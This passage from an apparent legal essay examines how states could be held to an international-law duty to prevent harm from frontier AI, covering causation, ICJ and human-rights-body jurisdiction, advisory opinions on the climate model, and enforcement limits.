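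To get compensation, Kenya would have to prove that better regulation would have saved the hospitals. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, because the ICJ could not say with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted it. The Court formally declared that Serbia had broken its duty and treated that declaration as sufficient redress. Kenya would have a similar problem in a claim against the United States, because a determined thief might have stolen the model despite strict security rules.

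The judges in the climate proceedings rejected some participants' argument that nobody could prove causation when so many states contribute. They also refused to presume causation, as other participants wanted. They said a court can divide responsibility among several states and may exceptionally award a lump sum when the extent of the damage is uncertain. Scientists can estimate each country's share of emissions, but dividing responsibility by percentages among the United States, China and Malaysia would be fairly arbitrary, because their failures have no common unit and the hospitals might have been safe if any one of the three governments had done its job.

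These difficulties affect claims for money after a limited disaster much more than claims to make a state regulate before one.

### Which bodies can hear a claim

Existing human rights committees and courts have little power over the two states that matter most. The table shows the position of four states with important AI developers.

| Route | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
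| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998, not ratified | Party since 1976 | Party since 1980 |
| Complaints by individuals under the Covenant's first protocol | No | No | No | Yes |
| Complaints by other states under Article 41 of the Covenant | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Regional human rights body | Inter-American Commission, recommendations only | None | European Court | European Court |
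| Compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ | Withdrawn in 1985 | Not accepted | Accepted, with exceptions | Withdrawn in 1974 |
| Regular review by the UN Human Rights Committee | Yes | Only for Hong Kong and Macau | Yes | Yes |
| Right to life under a human rights treaty in domestic courts | Not directly enforceable | No realistic route | Yes, through the Human Rights Act | Yes |

The ICJ can decide a case only if the state concerned has consented, either in advance or for that case. This applies even when the duty is *erga omnes*, meaning owed to the whole world. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court could hear Bosnia's case only under a clause in the Genocide Convention, so it could not rule on breaches of other duties, even *erga omnes* ones. No similar treaty clause gives the Court power over disputes about AI.

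Britain is therefore the only one of the four that another state could easily take to the ICJ, though Kenya could not, because Britain excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought comparable cases against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Britain then changed its terms to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons. A state planning a case about AI should first set out its complaint to Britain formally and in detail, and should expect Britain to consider a similar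 exclusion for AI.

Disputes about jurisdiction also take time. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024, accusing it of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its support for Israel. *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that two and a half years later, Germany was still asking the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Even a final judgment would be hard to enforce against any of the four states, because enforcement is up to the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986.

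As the table shows, the United States has accepted complaints by other states. Australia has accepted the same procedure, so it could complain to the Human Rights Committee that the United States is failing to protect life from AI. But it would have to overcome the American view that the Covenant protects only people on American territory, perhaps by complaining about the danger to Americans. No state has used this procedure, and the Committee could only help the two governments look for a settlement and report on the facts.

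Individuals can petition the Inter-American Commission against the United States under the American Declaration of 1948. In 2005 Inuit petitioners complained that American greenhouse gas emissions were violating their rights, but the Commission declined to proceed because they had not provided enough information. A petition about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone would probably fail too.

Regular reviews do not require a victim. When the Human Rights Committee next examines the United States, campaigners can send it evidence about frontier AI, and the Committee can ask American officials how they supervise the developers. The Committee on the Rights of the Child can ask China how it supervises developers to protect children's lives. These bodies can only make recommendations, and a government may refuse to take part. The United States did not attend a separate review by the UN Human Rights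 Council in November 2025.

American courts would be little help either. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the main articles were not directly enforceable in its courts, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 2004. In *DeShaney* (1989), the Court held that the Constitution's due process clause does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. British judges can declare a law incompatible with the right to life but cannot strike it down. France's highest administrative court went further on climate change in 2021, when it ordered the government to take additional measures to cut emissions. A well-prepared case about AI would have its best chance in France or a country such as the Netherlands, where *Urgenda* succeeded, but neither government could regulate a laboratory in California.

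### Asking the Court for its opinion

The ICJ can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. The UN General Assembly can request one on any legal question, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there. The opinion would not bind them, but it would be the most authoritative statement available of their duties.

The climate opinion began with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in 2019. They first lobbied their own governments and later sought support beyond the region (Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026)). Vanuatu led a coalition of small island states that took up the idea. The Assembly requested the opinion by consensus on 29 March 2023 (UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion*). A record number of states and organisations took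 part in the proceedings (IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025)). The Court delivered the opinion on 23 July 2025, nearly 28 months after the request and about six years after the students began.

That is very slow compared with the pace of AI development. In the same month as the Assembly's request, an open letter called on AI developers to pause for six months, as Druzin and colleagues recount. The judges took more than four times that long to deliver their opinion, and by then DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models that challenged the leading American ones. At the same pace, a request made in January 2027 would produce an opinion in May 2029.

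The Court can work faster. The Assembly asked about Israel's wall in December 2003, and the Court answered seven months later. The Assembly could also ask for urgent treatment of a question about AI, although fewer states might then have time to prepare their arguments. Delay matters less if the question is about general duties, such as any duty to assess a training run in advance, because the answer would remain useful after the models had changed.

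No UN body appears to have asked the ICJ for an opinion on AI, and no government is known to be leading a campaign for one, as Vanuatu did on climate change. States have preferred discussion, and in December 2025 a General Assembly resolution arranged a three-day meeting in Geneva where governments could share their views on military AI, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Assembly could request an opinion without consensus. It asked about the legality of nuclear weapons in 1994, although the United States, Britain and France voted against the request.

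Requesting an advisory opinion would also be risky. The judges could say that the duty of prevention covers only the environment, or give an evasive answer, as the court did about nuclear weapons in 1996. Governments that oppose regulation would quote such an opinion for decades. The scientific evidence is also weaker than it was for climate change. The judges met experts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in November 2024 (Carbon Brief's *ICJ*), and those experts could present findings that governments had already approved line by line. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually offer findings with similar backing. Advocates therefore have a reason to wait for the panel's findings, but waiting would lengthen an already slow process.

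A favourable opinion would still need political support. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution to follow up the Court's climate opinion. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* notes that the resolution is not binding, and quotes a delegate who considered the Court's approach an overreach that would interfere with states' right to manage their energy policy. A government that wanted to keep control of its AI policy could object on similar grounds.

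### What an unenforceable duty is worth

If nobody can force the United States or China to perform the duty, it may be empty. The 19th-century legal philosopher John Austin thought that law consisted of commands backed by sanctions, so he did not count international law as law in the strict sense. Even if his definition is wrong, a duty that nobody enforces may not change what states do. In 2002, the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries and found that ratifying a human rights treaty was not reliably followed by better treatment of people. Some countries that ratified had worse records than similar countries that did not.

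Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2009 that human rights treaties improved respect for rights in some countries, mainly those in transition between dictatorship and democracy. People there had both a reason to rely on the treaty and some freedom to organise and sue. Her findings are less encouraging for AI, because this mechanism is weakest in the two countries that host most of the frontier developers. The United States is a long-established democracy whose courts will not apply the Covenant directly, and Chinese courts do not hold the government to human rights treaties.

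Druzin and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that if the duty exists, "the basic legal framework would be in place" to deal with the threat. This claims too much, because a framework also needs detailed rules and somebody to apply them. But states do sometimes change course when no one can force them to. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear, ignored an interim order to avoid further tests, and withdrew from the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 1974 it nevertheless announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the Court held that the announcement was legally binding. The lawsuit was only part of the reason, since France also faced protests and was increasingly able to test underground.

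Britain at first dismissed a 2019 advisory opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand them to Mauritius. British ministers said the legal uncertainty threatened the future of the military base there. Britain could lawfully have disagreed with the opinion, but the opinion still made the existing policy harder to keep. A similar opinion on AI might have most effect on countries such as Britain and France, which care about their legal reputation and have some influence over chips, data centres and access to markets.

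The duty could also help governments that already want to regulate. If a company challenged the refusal of a licence, or a trading partner complained about a ban on a dangerous model, the government could answer that it was protecting life as international law requires. American judges have long read unclear statutes, where possible, to avoid conflict with international law. An agency with vaguely worded powers over AI could use that practice to defend a safety rule, unless Congress had clearly denied it the power to make such a rule.

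An ICJ opinion on AI could help litigation in countries where judges apply international law more readily. The International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* predicts that the 2026 follow-up resolution will become a standard reference in future climate cases, and an opinion on AI could serve national courts in a similar way. The opinion would be most useful to a judge who already thought the government had done too little but was unsure whether the law allowed a court to say so.

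Other states can apply some pressure. An injured state may respond with countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations to the responsible state, such as a trade commitment, until that state complies. The International Law Commission left open whether states that have suffered no injury may do the same. They can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to buy a country's AI services. A breach of the duty would not entitle any state to bomb a data centre, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Economic pressure on the United States or China would be expensive for most countries, and few would bear the cost over a danger that their own experts dispute. Many more might do so after a serious loss of control over AI that people survived. If they had already invoked the duty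 by then, the responsible government would find it harder to claim that nobody had told it of its obligations.
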